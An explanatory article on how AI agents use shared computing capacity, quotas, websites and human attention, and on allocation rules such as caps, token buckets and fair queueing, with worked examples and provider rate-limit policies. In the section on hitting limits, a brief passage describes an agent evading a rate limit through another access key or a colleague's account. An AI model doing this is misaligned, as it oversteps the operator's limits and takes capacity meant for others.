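# How AI agents should refuse or throttle requests that would monopolize shared resources

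## Shared capacity and what it means to take too much of it

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop to work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine, a web browser or a code interpreter. Most agents run on capacity that many people share. One person's request, even if made in good faith, can take up so much of it that others wait for hours or get nothing. Designers of operating systems and computer networks have dealt with this problem for decades, mostly by building rules into the systems that allocate capacity. An agent can also decline a request, slow it down or ask the user whether it can wait. Engineers and companies disagree about which of these an agent should do, and how much of the decision should be left to it.

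A *principal* is anyone whose instructions the agent acts on. Principals include the users and the *operator*, which deploys the agent and sets the rules for its users, for example an employer that gives its staff an assistant. A request from one principal can take capacity from another, such as a colleague, or from someone who gives the agent no instructions, such as a reader of a website the agent is searching.

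### How one request turns into many

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides the agent's loop into three repeating steps: the model plans how to make progress, acts through a tool, and observes the outcome. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts the model and tool calls made by ten applications, including coding agents, browser agents and research assistants. The 4,641 test requests led to 64,924 model calls and 118,274 tool calls, or about 14 and 25 per request. In five of the ten applications, tools took up at least as much of the running time as the model, so a search service or test environment can run short of capacity while the model still has some to spare.

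Providers measure a model's work in tokens, the fragments of words that it reads and writes. An agent reads far more than it writes. Anthropic explains in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that every round of tool use sends a new request containing the whole conversation so far plus the latest results. If the conversation grows by 5,000 tokens a step, the fortieth request contains 200,000 tokens, and the forty requests together contain 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40), or 4.1 million. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total. Caching lets the model reread old text at a lower rate, but the rereading still counts towards the user's limits.

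Measured totals are of the same order of magnitude. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models from 2025 on 500 software problems and found that an agent used on average about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code. On *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step tool use, the newer models Grok-4.5 and Seed-2.1-Pro used 1.12 and 1.25 million tokens per task, partly because both issued few tool calls at a time and so repeated the loop more often. Token use is also hard to predict. When Bai and colleagues gave the same model the same problem four times, the run that used the most tokens typically used twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and in extreme cases thirty times as many.

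An agent can also start helper agents, each a separate copy of the model with its own history to reread. Anthropic says a team of Claude Code agents uses about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when the helpers run in planning mode. A helper keeps using tokens until it shuts down, and a scheduled task runs at its set interval with its full history, even when no one is at the keyboard. Even an idle session can occupy capacity. Chang and colleagues found production sessions that sat idle for minutes to hours between steps while holding on to their files and working memory. In their controlled tests, a single session's environment took up as much as 28 gigabytes.

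### Four kinds of shared capacity

*Shared capacity* is any limited resource that several people depend on, so one person's use can leave less for others. Agents use four kinds: the provider's computing power, the operator's quotas, outside services and human attention. These differ most in who is harmed when they run out.

Computing power means the processors on which the provider runs its models. GitHub, the code-hosting company, ran short in April 2026 because long sessions with several agents working in parallel were using far more than its Copilot subscriptions allowed for. The company paused new sign-ups and tightened usage limits, arguing that otherwise "service quality degrades for everyone". It began accepting new subscribers again in June, according to GitHub's *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (2026). This kind of shortage makes service slow or unavailable for existing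 customers and keeps new ones from signing up. GitHub gave no figure for how much service its other customers had lost.

A provider's financial losses are separate from a shortage of capacity, though providers tend to announce the two together. Until GitHub began charging by consumption on 1 June 2026, a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost a Copilot user the same, and GitHub paid much of the difference. Willison (2025), a developer who writes about AI tools, reproduced a notice in which Anthropic described a user on a $200 plan who had consumed tens of thousands of dollars' worth of model usage. Such a loss results from the provider's pricing and takes nothing from other customers unless the processors are full. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic also told subscribers in July 2025 that people who ran Claude around the clock in the background were affecting capacity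 for everyone. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) likewise describes both reduced availability for everyday users and a computing bill that the provider has to pay.

An operator's quotas are the allowances that an organisation buys from a provider for its users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise consumption guide*, all the users of an organisation draw on one pool, and hitting the organisation-wide spending limit "affects everyone simultaneously". The operator pays for the tokens, but when a department uses up its monthly budget, colleagues lose the assistant until an administrator raises the budget or the next month begins. Spending limits and rate limits run out separately. Anthropic applies both to Claude Tag, an assistant that a whole workplace can address in its Slack channels. An organisation with many busy channels can reach the rate limit with plenty of its budget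 unspent. The requester then has to wait, usually for a few seconds, and a bigger budget would not help. Work in those channels is billed to the organisation, so the person who requests it doesn't risk using up a personal allowance.

When an agent visits outside services, such as websites and databases, on a user's behalf, the cost of serving it falls on people who had no part in the request. Antipov (2026), in *Вместо посетителей — счёт за серверы*, recounts a hypothetical example from Matthew Prince, the head of the web-infrastructure company Cloudflare. To find someone a place for dinner, an agent reads the sites of 1,000 restaurants where a person would have looked at two or three, and 999 owners pay to serve it without gaining a customer. Cloudflare sells tools for controlling such visits, so it has reason to emphasize them. Still, automated programs now generate more than half of the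 traffic to sites on its network, and agents are the fastest-growing part, according to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026).

In April 2025, about two thirds of Wikipedia's most resource-intensive traffic came from automated programs, according to heise online's *AI scrapers strain Wikipedia*, and the Wikimedia Foundation repeatedly blocked them so that people could keep reading. "Our content is free, our infrastructure is not," its staff wrote in The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's newspaper. These programs were scrapers that copied as much as they could, which uses more resources than an assistant doing a task for one user, so the figure is only indirect evidence about agents. GitHub has more direct experience. In October 2025 it set out to increase its capacity tenfold, and by February 2026 it was designing for thirty times its existing scale, mainly because of software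 development by agents. Under such load, queues grow, programs that get no answer try again, and the retries add to the traffic and cause further delays. Some of the load is also unnecessary. In one search application that Chang and colleagues examined, queries that came up more than once made up 67.3% of all search calls, and a store of earlier results could have answered many of them.

Human attention is the hardest of the four to increase. Agents use it up when they submit code for a volunteer to review, write to an office that must reply, or send their own actions to a supervisor for approval. Reid and colleagues list, as one hazard of interacting agents, that oversight can become overloaded before people can step in. An agent can draft a hundred letters in the time an official takes to read one, so a surge of requests to a public body takes the senders almost no effort and makes every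 other applicant wait.

### Why size alone does no harm

*Contention* occurs when total demand exceeds available capacity. Without contention, a large request takes nothing from other users, because idle processor time can't be saved for later. During contention, every token that goes to one user makes another user wait. To *monopolize* shared capacity is to use so much of it during contention that others lose service they would otherwise have had.

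Operators already count on some users leaving capacity idle. For an organisation of 200 users, Anthropic suggests a limit of 20,000 tokens a minute per user, or 4 million in total. The limit applies only to the total, so one user can go well past 20,000 while others are away. Larger organisations need less per user because a smaller share of their staff works at once. Engineers call a rule *work-conserving* if it never leaves capacity idle while someone is waiting for it. GitHub had a similar aim when it let businesses pool their employees' Copilot credits, which it said would help eliminate "stranded capacity", or credit that one employee left unused and others could not use.

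A processor is free again once a job finishes, but tokens bought from a monthly budget reduce what is left for the rest of the month. A night job that disturbs nobody when it runs can therefore still leave colleagues without an assistant in the last week of the month.

There are four basic ways to hold back a request that threatens other people's service. A *cap*, or quota, is a fixed limit on what one user may consume in a period. *Throttling* a request means carrying it out more slowly or in smaller pieces. *Deferring* it means postponing it until capacity is free, and *refusing* it means declining to carry it out.

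### The archive job

Suppose twenty staff at a workplace share one assistant that can process 1,000,000 tokens an hour. One of them asks it to read and index the organisation's archive, which would take 3,000,000 tokens, fewer than Grok-4.5 uses on three average tasks in *E-Bench*. The other nineteen normally use 30,000 tokens an hour each, or 570,000 in total. In a busy hour they want 60,000 each, or 1,140,000 in total.

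If the job starts at midnight, it runs alone and finishes at three without delaying anyone. Suppose it starts at nine on an ordinary morning instead. The assistant divides the archive among helper agents, which put all their calls in the queue at once, and the system serves calls in order of arrival. This arrangement is common. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) notes that vLLM and SGLang, two engines that providers use to run models, schedule requests this way. The archive job then takes the entire capacity for three hours, and the nineteen colleagues get nothing until noon. By then, 1,710,000 tokens of their work have piled up. New requests keep arriving at 570,000 tokens an hour, which leaves 430,000 an hour for the backlog, so the queue clears at about four in the afternoon.

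The helpers matter here. A single agent that waited for each answer before sending its next call would let the colleagues' calls slip in between. With everything in the queue at once, the short requests sit behind the long job, a pattern that engineers call head-of-line blocking. Lee and colleagues measure the damage as *slowdown*:

slowdown = (running time under sharing + waiting time) ÷ running time alone

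A colleague who sends a one-minute request just after nine waits 180 minutes for it to start, so the request has a slowdown of 181. The archive job has a slowdown of 1, the lowest possible value.

First come, first served is work-conserving, and the assistant runs at full capacity from nine until four, so the delays don't come from wasted capacity. If the archive job had used only the 430,000 tokens an hour that the colleagues left free, no colleague would have waited, but the person who wanted the archive would have waited four hours longer, until about four. On a busy day, even this would not prevent delays, because the nineteen colleagues alone want 140,000 tokens an hour more than are available. Someone then has to get less than they want, with or without the archive job, and a rule has to determine who.

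### Five answers

Under fixed caps, each user gets a set amount per period, and the archive job stops when its owner has used that amount. Fair sharing, which network engineers call fair queueing, limits no one while capacity is plentiful and divides it evenly when there is too little. Priority classes put urgent requests ahead of those that can wait, so the archive would probably go last. Under impact-based refusal, the agent estimates how a request would affect other people and limits or declines it on that basis. In the remaining approach, the agent explains how the job would affect others and then leaves the choice to the user.

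Supporters of these positions disagree on three questions. The first is whether an operator or an agent can tell abuse from honest heavy use. If neither can, any rule that relies on judging requests will restrict an employee with a large archive as well as an attacker. The second is whether agents hold back when no enforced limit makes them. An operator who trusts the agent's own estimate of harm assumes that they do. The third is who loses when an operator limits access. Twenty equal shares, though seemingly neutral, are harder on someone who cannot do the job without the assistant than on someone who needs it for an occasional letter.

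## Fixed limits for each user

Under a fixed cap, each of the twenty staff who share the assistant gets the same allowance, say 50,000 tokens an hour. A program outside the model counts each person's tokens and holds back further requests from anyone who has reached the limit. The twenty allowances total 1,000,000 tokens an hour, exactly what the assistant can process, so no one can shut out the others.

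The main advantage of a fixed limit is that nobody has to judge how important a request is, so users can't get more by inventing a deadline. The limit also holds when the agent itself is at fault, for instance when it repeats the same search all night. Users can easily understand the rule and work out in advance when a job will finish. Some public bodies similarly protect their officials' time by capping the number of applications one person may submit.

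### The token bucket

If an allowance of 50,000 tokens resets on the hour, someone can use all of it at 9:59 and all of the next one at 10:00, for a total of 100,000 tokens within about a minute. The *token bucket* method counts usage without a reset. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the documentation for customers whose programs call its models, says the company uses this method. The tokens in the bucket are permits, and in this example each permit allows the use of one model token.

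1. The bucket starts full, with B tokens in it.
2. New tokens arrive at a constant rate r. Once the bucket holds B, any further tokens are lost.
3. A request that costs c tokens goes ahead if the bucket holds at least c, and the program removes c from the bucket.
4. If the bucket holds a smaller amount b, the request has to wait for a time of (c − b) ÷ r.

At the start of any period the bucket holds at most B, and over a time t it gains at most rt. Nobody can take out more than that, so

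use over any period t ≤ B + rt

If B is 100,000 tokens and r is 50,000 an hour, a user can consume at most 150,000 tokens in any one hour, 500,000 in eight hours and 1,300,000 in a day. A full bucket therefore triples what the user can consume in an hour, but raises the average over a day only from 50,000 an hour to about 54,000. Someone who has 20,000 tokens left and needs 45,000 waits half an hour. A single request for more than 100,000 can never go through, so the agent has to split it.

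The bound applies to each user separately. Twenty full buckets hold 2,000,000 tokens, or two hours of the assistant's capacity. If everyone empties their bucket at nine o'clock, a queue forms even though nobody has exceeded a limit. A smaller bucket reduces this risk. Anthropic warns its customers that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, which leaves almost no room for bursts.

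### How AI providers set their limits

Anthropic sets separate per-minute limits for each class of model on requests, input tokens (what the model reads) and output tokens (what it writes). OpenAI's *Rate limits* gives one combined figure for tokens. Both companies move customers who use or buy more to higher tiers.

| Provider and model | Tier | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
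| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | Lowest standard | 4,000 | 500,000 input, 100,000 output |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | Highest standard | 13,000 | 4,000,000 input, 800,000 output |
| OpenAI, Astra | Lowest paid | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |
| OpenAI, Astra | Highest paid | 15,000 | 40,000,000 |

Google limits requests per minute, input tokens per minute and requests per day for its Gemini models. It also limits some customers' spending to $10 or $200 in any ten minutes, depending on their tier. All three companies give much the same reasons for their limits: preventing abuse, sharing access fairly and keeping the service running. Anthropic also cites protection against unintended spending. It says its limits are maximums and don't guarantee anyone a minimum.

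A second kind of limit restricts how fast use may grow. Anthropic can reject requests after a sharp increase in use even when the customer is below every per-minute limit. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that customers already sending 1,000,000 input tokens a minute should increase their rate by no more than 50% every fifteen minutes. An agent that starts fifty helpers at once is likely to exceed such a limit.

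Providers apply these limits to a whole organisation or project, so the limits do not stop one user from taking capacity that colleagues need. The operator has to set its own limits within them. OpenAI recommends a daily, weekly or monthly limit for each user, with a hard stop or a manual review for those who exceed it.

### Weekly limits on Claude Code

Assistants sold for a flat monthly fee limit how much each subscriber can use them. Anthropic gives most paying subscribers one allowance that resets every five hours and another that resets every week. It announced the weekly limit on 28 July 2025 and estimated that it would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers, according to the notice that Willison reproduced. The company complained to VentureBeat about round-the-clock use, account sharing and the resale of access. Most subscribers to the $200 plan could expect 240 to 480 hours a week with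 the Sonnet 4 model and 24 to 40 hours with the larger Opus 4. Because a week has 168 hours, a subscriber could reach the Sonnet limit only by running several sessions at once.

Since then Anthropic has changed the limits repeatedly. In the second half of March 2026 it doubled the five-hour allowance outside weekday peak hours, according to its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026). On 26 March an Anthropic engineer announced that the allowance would run out faster during those peak hours. In posts quoted in TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* (2026), the engineer wrote that about 7% of users would hit limits they would not have hit otherwise, and that people with large background jobs could make their allowance last longer by moving them to quieter times.

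In May, after agreeing to use a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 processors, Anthropic lifted the peak-hour reduction on Claude Code and doubled its five-hour limits. It also raised the weekly limits by 50% for the summer, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026). On 14 September it replaced that increase with a permanent one of 25%, which left the weekly limits 17% lower than in the summer but still higher than in the spring. The developer Reece (2026) had to read the announcement several times before concluding that it was bad news. At the end of October Anthropic dropped the five-hour limit for verified subscribers to its $200 plan, now called Ultra, but kept the weekly one.

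The weekly limit mainly restrains the total cost of heavy users, since a token used at three in the morning counts towards it as much as one used at the busiest hour. The peak-hour reduction was meant to ease contention, and Anthropic withdrew it when it obtained more processors. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* likewise describes the five-hour and peak-hour caps as rationing to avoid overwhelming the company's servers.

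According to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, subscribers who reach a cap can pay Anthropic's metered rates to continue. The payment covers the provider's costs but doesn't help other customers if the processors are already full.

This history weakens the claim that caps are predictable, because subscribers can plan around a cap only until the provider changes it. Anthropic reserves the right to adjust its limits at its own discretion, and it isn't the only provider to change them. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Why is “No weekly rate limit” no longer true?*, subscribers to the top plan of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported that the company had changed the plan's description to "Highest weekly rate limits".

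### What an agent should do when it reaches a limit

A program that exceeds a provider's limit receives error 429, the web's code for "too many requests". The reply often includes a retry-after field, which gives a waiting time in seconds. An agent should first check which limit it has reached, because the same code covers several situations. After an ordinary rate limit, it can wait and resume. If its use grew too fast, it should resume at a lower rate and increase it gradually. If the organisation has reached Anthropic's monthly spending cap, the reply contains no waiting time, and every retry fails until the next month begins or someone raises the cap. In that case, the agent should stop and tell the user.

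OpenAI advises customers to treat the stated waiting time as a minimum and add a small random delay, so that programs given the same waiting time don't all retry at once. If no time is stated, the program should use *exponential backoff*, which means waiting briefly after the first failure, for example one second, and roughly doubling the wait after each further failure, again with some randomness. It should also limit the number of attempts and the total time spent on them. If the stated wait is longer than the program can accommodate, OpenAI advises deferring the request rather than retrying early.

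Retrying too soon makes matters worse, since OpenAI counts failed requests towards the limit. Retries can also multiply unnoticed. If an agent makes six attempts through a software library that tries each one three times, one request becomes eighteen. Helper agents usually share the allowance of the agent that started them, so when that agent pauses, it has to pause them too.

A language model can also look for a way around the limit, which an ordinary program won't do unless it's written to. It might try another access key or a colleague's account. A new key doesn't raise the limit at Google, which counts use per project, but a second account might work, and it would take capacity that the operator meant for someone else. The agent should treat the limit as the operator's decision. It can still help the user by saying how much of the job is finished and when the rest can continue, or by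 offering a smaller version that fits the allowance.

The agent can often avoid the error. Anthropic and OpenAI can report the remaining allowance with each reply, so an agent can spread out its work in advance. For example, an agent with an allowance of 50,000 tokens an hour would read one 5,000-token file every six minutes.

### The archive job under a cap

Suppose the workplace caps each user at 50,000 tokens an hour, with no burst allowance. The archive job needs 3,000,000 tokens, so it takes 60 hours. If it starts at nine on Monday morning, it ends at nine on Wednesday evening. The nineteen colleagues have no trouble, but the archive job would have taken three hours alone on the system, so its slowdown is 20.

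On an ordinary morning, the colleagues use 570,000 tokens an hour and the archive job uses 50,000. The remaining 380,000 go unused while the job waits for its next allowance. If the colleagues work from nine to five and nobody else uses the assistant at night, about 43 million tokens go unused over those 60 hours, enough to index the archive fourteen times.

The most serious objection to caps is that one user can't borrow what another leaves unused. Cunningham (2026) makes this point about rate limits in *Token Management in Multi-Tenant AI Inference Platforms*, describing them as not work-conserving. The person with the archive waits more than two days longer than they would if the job could use whatever the others left free, and no colleague gains from the delay.

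The objection is weaker for a monthly token budget, where whatever the cap holds back today is still there for colleagues tomorrow.

A higher cap reduces the waste but also the protection. A cap of 430,000 tokens an hour would leave room for one archive job on an ordinary day, but three such jobs at once would use 1,290,000, more than the total capacity, even though each stayed within its limit. An operator who chooses a single cap has to guess how many people will use their full allowance at the same time.

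### Requests of unequal cost

A cap is fair only if it reflects how much each request takes from others. A limit of twenty requests a minute counts a one-line question the same as a 200,000-token conversation. Counting tokens is better but still inexact. Cunningham notes that two requests can differ by a factor of ten in processor time and memory, depending on their length and the model's design.

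The memory is easy to calculate. While a model works on a conversation, it stores intermediate results for every token in what engineers call the key-value cache. The space per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × size of each head × bytes per number

For a fairly small model with 32 layers, 8 heads of size 128 and 2 bytes per number, this comes to 131,072 bytes per token. A conversation of 200,000 tokens occupies about 26 gigabytes for as long as the model is processing it. Two hundred questions of 1,000 tokens each contain the same number of tokens, but they need only about 0.13 gigabytes at a time if the system answers them one after another.

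Providers have corrected for some of this. Anthropic's output limits are a fifth of its input limits, and its lowest standard tier allows a quarter as many tokens for Fable 5.2 as for Opus 5.5. OpenAI has a separate limit for long conversations. The Virtual Token Counter, a scheduler for fair sharing, also weights input and output differently. For most models, Anthropic's per-minute limits exclude text that the model rereads from the cache. In the earlier example of forty requests, only about 200,000 of the 4.1 million tokens are new, so an agent with good caching reaches these limits much later.

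Token limits don't cover outside services or human attention, so an operator who wants to protect those needs separate caps, such as a maximum number of visits to each website or letters to each office.

### One person with several accounts

A cap on each account limits each person only if each person has one account. With k accounts, a person can use up to k(B + rt). Ten accounts with 50,000 tokens an hour each would finish the archive in six hours and take half the assistant's capacity during that time. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, lists queries spread over many false identities among the threats from users. People also share accounts. If they use a shared account moderately, they get less than their fair share, and if they use it constantly, they break the provider's assumption that a subscriber is inactive for part of the day.

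Extra accounts are less of a problem for an employer, which knows its staff and can give each of them exactly one, than for a public service that accepts anyone with an email address. Anthropic starts some new organisations on lower limits until they have a history of use. When it dropped the five-hour limit for Ultra subscribers, it kept the limit for some newer accounts until it had verified them, to guard against fraud and abuse, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). Such checks make extra accounts harder to get, but they also burden honest newcomers. Systems such as FairServe, which try to throttle only abusive users, have the same difficulty.

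### Making caps less wasteful

The simplest fix is a *burst allowance*, a larger bucket that suits people who work in short spurts. It barely helps the archive job, since a full bucket of 100,000 tokens shortens the 60 hours to 58. A bucket of 3,000,000 would let the whole job run at once, but it would allow this at nine in the morning as well as at midnight, and a morning run would again leave the colleagues with nothing until noon.

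Borrowing lets one user take capacity that others leave unused. Anthropic offers a simple form of it to organisations that divide their staff or projects into workspaces. If an organisation may use 40,000 input tokens a minute and limits one workspace to 30,000, the other workspaces can use the remaining 10,000 plus whatever the first one leaves unused, because the limit doesn't reserve any tokens for that workspace.

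Cunningham proposes a more elaborate system called token pools. Each customer has a baseline of tokens per second, memory and simultaneous requests. Most classes of customer may exceed the baseline while there is room, and when the pool is full the system admits only requests above a certain priority. Staying above the baseline for long lowers a customer's priority, but a short burst barely does, because the system uses a moving average of the excess, called the burst score. If the archive job ran at 430,000 tokens an hour against a baseline of 50,000, its burst score would approach 430,000 ÷ 50,000 − 1 = 7.6, and under Cunningham's typical settings this alone would divide its priority by 8.6.

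In a test under overload, 99% of the requests with guaranteed capacity took less than 1.2 seconds, compared with more than 19 seconds in a system that admitted everything. The result shows that controlling admission protects customers with guaranteed capacity. Because the test compared token pools with a system that had no limits, it doesn't show how much they improve on ordinary caps.

A third fix is a limit that applies only when load is high. Anthropic's peak-hour reduction of March 2026 did this by time of day. If the workplace applied its hourly cap of 50,000 tokens only from nine to five, the archive job would process 400,000 tokens during Monday's working hours and the other 2,600,000 after five o'clock. It would finish at about 7:40 that evening, two days earlier than under a permanent cap, without delaying any colleagues. A timetable is easy to explain, but it restricts people on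 quiet mornings and doesn't protect them on busy evenings.

The operator could instead apply the cap only when total demand exceeds capacity. A fixed cap can still waste capacity. Suppose fourteen colleagues want 70,000 tokens each in a busy hour and the other five want 10,000 each. Their requests and the archive job together exceed the assistant's capacity, so the cap of 50,000 takes effect. The fourteen get 700,000 tokens in total, the five get 50,000 and the archive job gets 50,000. That leaves 200,000 tokens unused while fifteen people wait.

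## Equal shares when there is not enough for everyone

A fair-sharing scheduler would have given out those 200,000 tokens. The five colleagues who want 10,000 each would get that amount, and the other fourteen and the archive job would split the remaining 950,000 equally, getting about 63,300 each instead of 50,000.

Supporters of this rule argue that an operator has no reason to restrict anyone while capacity is free. Once users have to wait for each other, everyone should get an equal share, or a share whose weight the operator set in advance. Nobody has to estimate how much harm a request would do or guess how many heavy users will be active at once.

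### From time-sharing computers to networks

The idea dates from when dozens of people shared one computer through terminals. In May 1975 the developers of Multics, an early system of this kind, proposed letting an administrator sort users into 16 groups and give each group a percentage of the machine, according to Multicians, a website on the system's history.

*A Fair Share Scheduler* (Kay and Lauder, 1988) describes the main teaching computer of a computer science department with 1,000 undergraduates and about 100 staff. Its operating system divided processor time among running programs, so students could get more processor time by running more programs. When one class had an assignment due, the machine slowed down for everyone. The department sometimes limited how many hours a week a student could be connected, but this often shut students out just before a deadline while the machine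 was lightly loaded.

Kay and Lauder's scheduler, Share, keeps a running total of what each user has consumed. In its first version, the total halved every three days. The higher a user's total is relative to the shares the administrator has given them, the slower the machine responds to them, but every process always gets something. Work done outside busy hours adds less to the total.

Network engineers faced the same problem where packets from many senders queue for one link. Demers, Keshav and Shenker (1989) point out in *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm* that under first come, first served, a sender that is fast enough can take almost the whole link. They thought it unrealistic to rely on senders' restraint, because software can malfunction and some people would alter it to benefit themselves at others' expense. John Nagle had proposed giving each sender a separate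 queue and taking one packet from each queue in turn. A sender that transmits too much then only makes its own queue longer.

A public office could answer letters by taking one from each sender in turn. Suppose one person's agent submits a hundred letters and nine other people then send one each. The office would answer all nine within its first ten replies, rather than after the hundred, as it would if it answered letters in order of arrival.

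Nagle's method gives more of the link to senders with large packets, since each turn allows one packet of any size. Demers and colleagues corrected this with *fair queueing*, which imitates a link that sends one bit from each queue in turn. Each packet gets a finishing number:

finishing number = starting number + packet size

A packet's starting number is the current round or the finishing number of the same sender's previous packet, whichever is later. The link always transmits the packet with the lowest finishing number next. If one sender's packets contain 1,000 bits and another's contain 100, the link transmits ten packets from the second sender for each one from the first. At any moment, the amount a sender has transmitted differs from the bit-by-bit ideal by at most one maximum-size packet.

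### Max-min fair shares

Fair queueing aims at a *max-min fair share*, a division in which nobody can get more without taking from someone who has the same or less. Demers and colleagues define it by a procedure. No user receives more than they request, the smallest allocation is as large as possible, and the same condition then applies to the remaining users and the remaining capacity. For a single resource this gives

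allocation = the smaller of the user's request and the fair share

where the fair share is the level at which the allocations add up to the whole capacity.

Suppose the capacity is 100 and four users want 10, 20, 30 and 90. An equal split would be 25 each, but the first two need only 10 and 20. That leaves 70 for the other two, or 35 each. The third needs only 30, so the fourth gets the last 40. The fair share is therefore 40, and the allocations are 10, 20, 30 and 40.

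An operator could instead cut every request by the same proportion, which would give the four users 6.7, 13.3, 20 and 60. But this rewards exaggeration. If the fourth user claimed to need 190, their allocation would rise from 60 to 76 at the others' expense. Under max-min sharing, the fourth user gets 40 whether they ask for 90 or 190. The third user could get 35 by asking for 50, but they can use only 30, and the extra 5 would come from the fourth user. Max-min sharing therefore removes the motive to exaggerate, but exaggeration can still hurt other users.

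With weighted shares, the scheduler raises each user's allocation in proportion to their weight. If two users with weights of 1 and 2 each want the whole resource, the first gets one third and the second gets two thirds.

### When users need several resources

An agent needs both processor time and memory, and some agents need much more of one than the other. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) extended max-min sharing to such cases. A user's dominant resource is the one they hold the largest fraction of, and that fraction is their dominant share. The rule equalizes dominant shares across users.

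In an example from Ghodsi and colleagues, two users share 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of the first user's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, which is one ninth of the processors and two ninths of the memory, so memory is that user's dominant resource. Each of the second user's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte, so processors are dominant. The scheduler repeatedly starts a task for the user with the smaller dominant share until the processors or memory run out.

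| | Tasks | Processors | Memory | Dominant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 3 | 3 of 9 | 12 of 18 GB | 2/3 |
| Second user | 2 | 6 of 9 | 2 of 18 GB | 2/3 |

All nine processors are busy, so four gigabytes of memory stay unused. If each user had received half of the machine, one would have had room for only 2.25 tasks and the other for 1.5.

Suppose the second user falsely claims to need 6 processors per task. The scheduler would still stop at a dominant share of two thirds, which would now be 6 processors and 1 gigabyte for a single task. The user's real tasks need a gigabyte each, so only one could run instead of two. Claiming 2 gigabytes per task instead of 1 wouldn't help either, because processors would still be the dominant resource and the user would still get 6 of them. But in a market where both users start with half of everything and trade, that second lie would raise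 the user's share of the processors from 55% to 60%.

Ghodsi and colleagues had seen users cheat. A search company gave dedicated machines to teams that kept them busy, for example 80% of the time, and some users ran programs that only occupied the processor. At a cloud provider with separate quotas for two kinds of task, users who ran into the lower quota disguised their tasks as the other kind.

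The protection against lying depends on conditions that real systems don't always meet. *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* (Parkes, Procaccia and Shah) notes that the theory assumes users need resources in fixed proportions. Agents fit this assumption poorly, because each new token needs more memory as a conversation grows. *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (Metin, 2025) also reports that users can get more than their fair share from the original algorithm by inflating their demands.

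### The Virtual Token Counter

Fair queueing can't be applied directly to language models because a router knows the size of a packet before sending it, while nobody knows how long a model's answer will be until it is finished. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, therefore charge clients for tokens as the model processes them. A client here is whoever the operator has decided to give a share. Their scheduler, the Virtual Token Counter, measures service as

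service = (input weight × input tokens) + (output weight × output tokens)

Output tokens usually have a higher weight than input tokens because the model generates them one at a time but can process many input tokens at once.

1. Every client has a counter that starts at zero.
2. When there is memory for another request, the scheduler picks the waiting client with the lowest counter, starts that client's oldest request and adds the weighted input tokens to the counter.
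3. Each output token that the model writes for a client raises that client's counter by the output weight.
4. When a client with nothing in the queue sends a new request, the scheduler lifts their counter to the lowest counter among the waiting clients, unless it is already higher.

The lift in step 4 prevents people from saving up unused shares. Suppose a colleague returns from a holiday with a counter of 100,000 and everyone else's is at 500,000. Without the lift, the scheduler would put all the colleague's requests first until the colleague had received 400,000 tokens' worth of service. The lift gives the colleague the same share as everyone else from the first request.

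The lift only raises counters, so a heavy user's record remains as long as their counter is above the others'. Share also keeps a record, but one that fades over time. Both methods can therefore slow someone down in the morning for work they did overnight, when nobody else needed the machine. Kay and Lauder reduced this effect by counting off-peak use at a lower rate, and an operator could do the same with the counters.

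Sheng and colleagues proved that the counters keep service nearly equal. Let U be the larger of two amounts: the weighted size of the longest permitted input, and the output weight times the number of tokens that fit in memory at once. Because the scheduler always picks the lowest counter, the counters of any two waiting clients can't drift more than U apart. For two clients who both have requests waiting throughout a period,

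difference in service ≤ 2U

The limit stays the same however long the period is. In one of their test set-ups, memory held 10,000 tokens. If an output token counts double, U is 20,000 and the difference is at most 40,000 weighted tokens, equivalent to 20,000 tokens of output. They also proved that no work-conserving scheduler that doesn't interrupt running requests can guarantee a limit less than half as large.

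The Virtual Token Counter only changes the order in which requests are served. Unlike a limit on requests per minute, it never rejects a request that would fit in memory. An operator can also give clients different shares by assigning each one a weight and dividing what the client adds to their counter by that weight.

### Why equal tokens can be unfair to agents

Two users can receive the same number of tokens over a day but wait very different lengths of time for them. Sheng and colleagues also limit how long a new request can wait to start when its user has nothing else running or waiting. With n clients, the wait is at most 2 × (n − 1) × U ÷ the lowest processing rate. For twenty users, a U of 20,000 and a rate of 1,000,000 weighted tokens an hour, the limit is about 46 minutes. Typical waits would be much shorter, but the guarantee is weak for someone with a one-minute question.

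Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Token Latency Fairness*, measured how long a light user waits when sharing a machine with a heavy user. With their own scheduler, FairInference, the light user's first token arrived after 3.2 seconds. The wait was 28 times as long, or about a minute and a half, with the Virtual Token Counter, and 66 times as long with the serving engine SGLang, which has no fairness rule. For users who stay within their fair share, FairInference aims to deliver each token at most a fixed delay later than if they had that share of the machine to themselves. A longer delay allows more sharing, while a delay of zero would in effect partition the machine and leave idle parts unused.

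An agent's model calls depend on one another, so delays add up. A wait of thirty seconds per call delays a user with a single question by thirty seconds and an agent with forty steps by twenty minutes.

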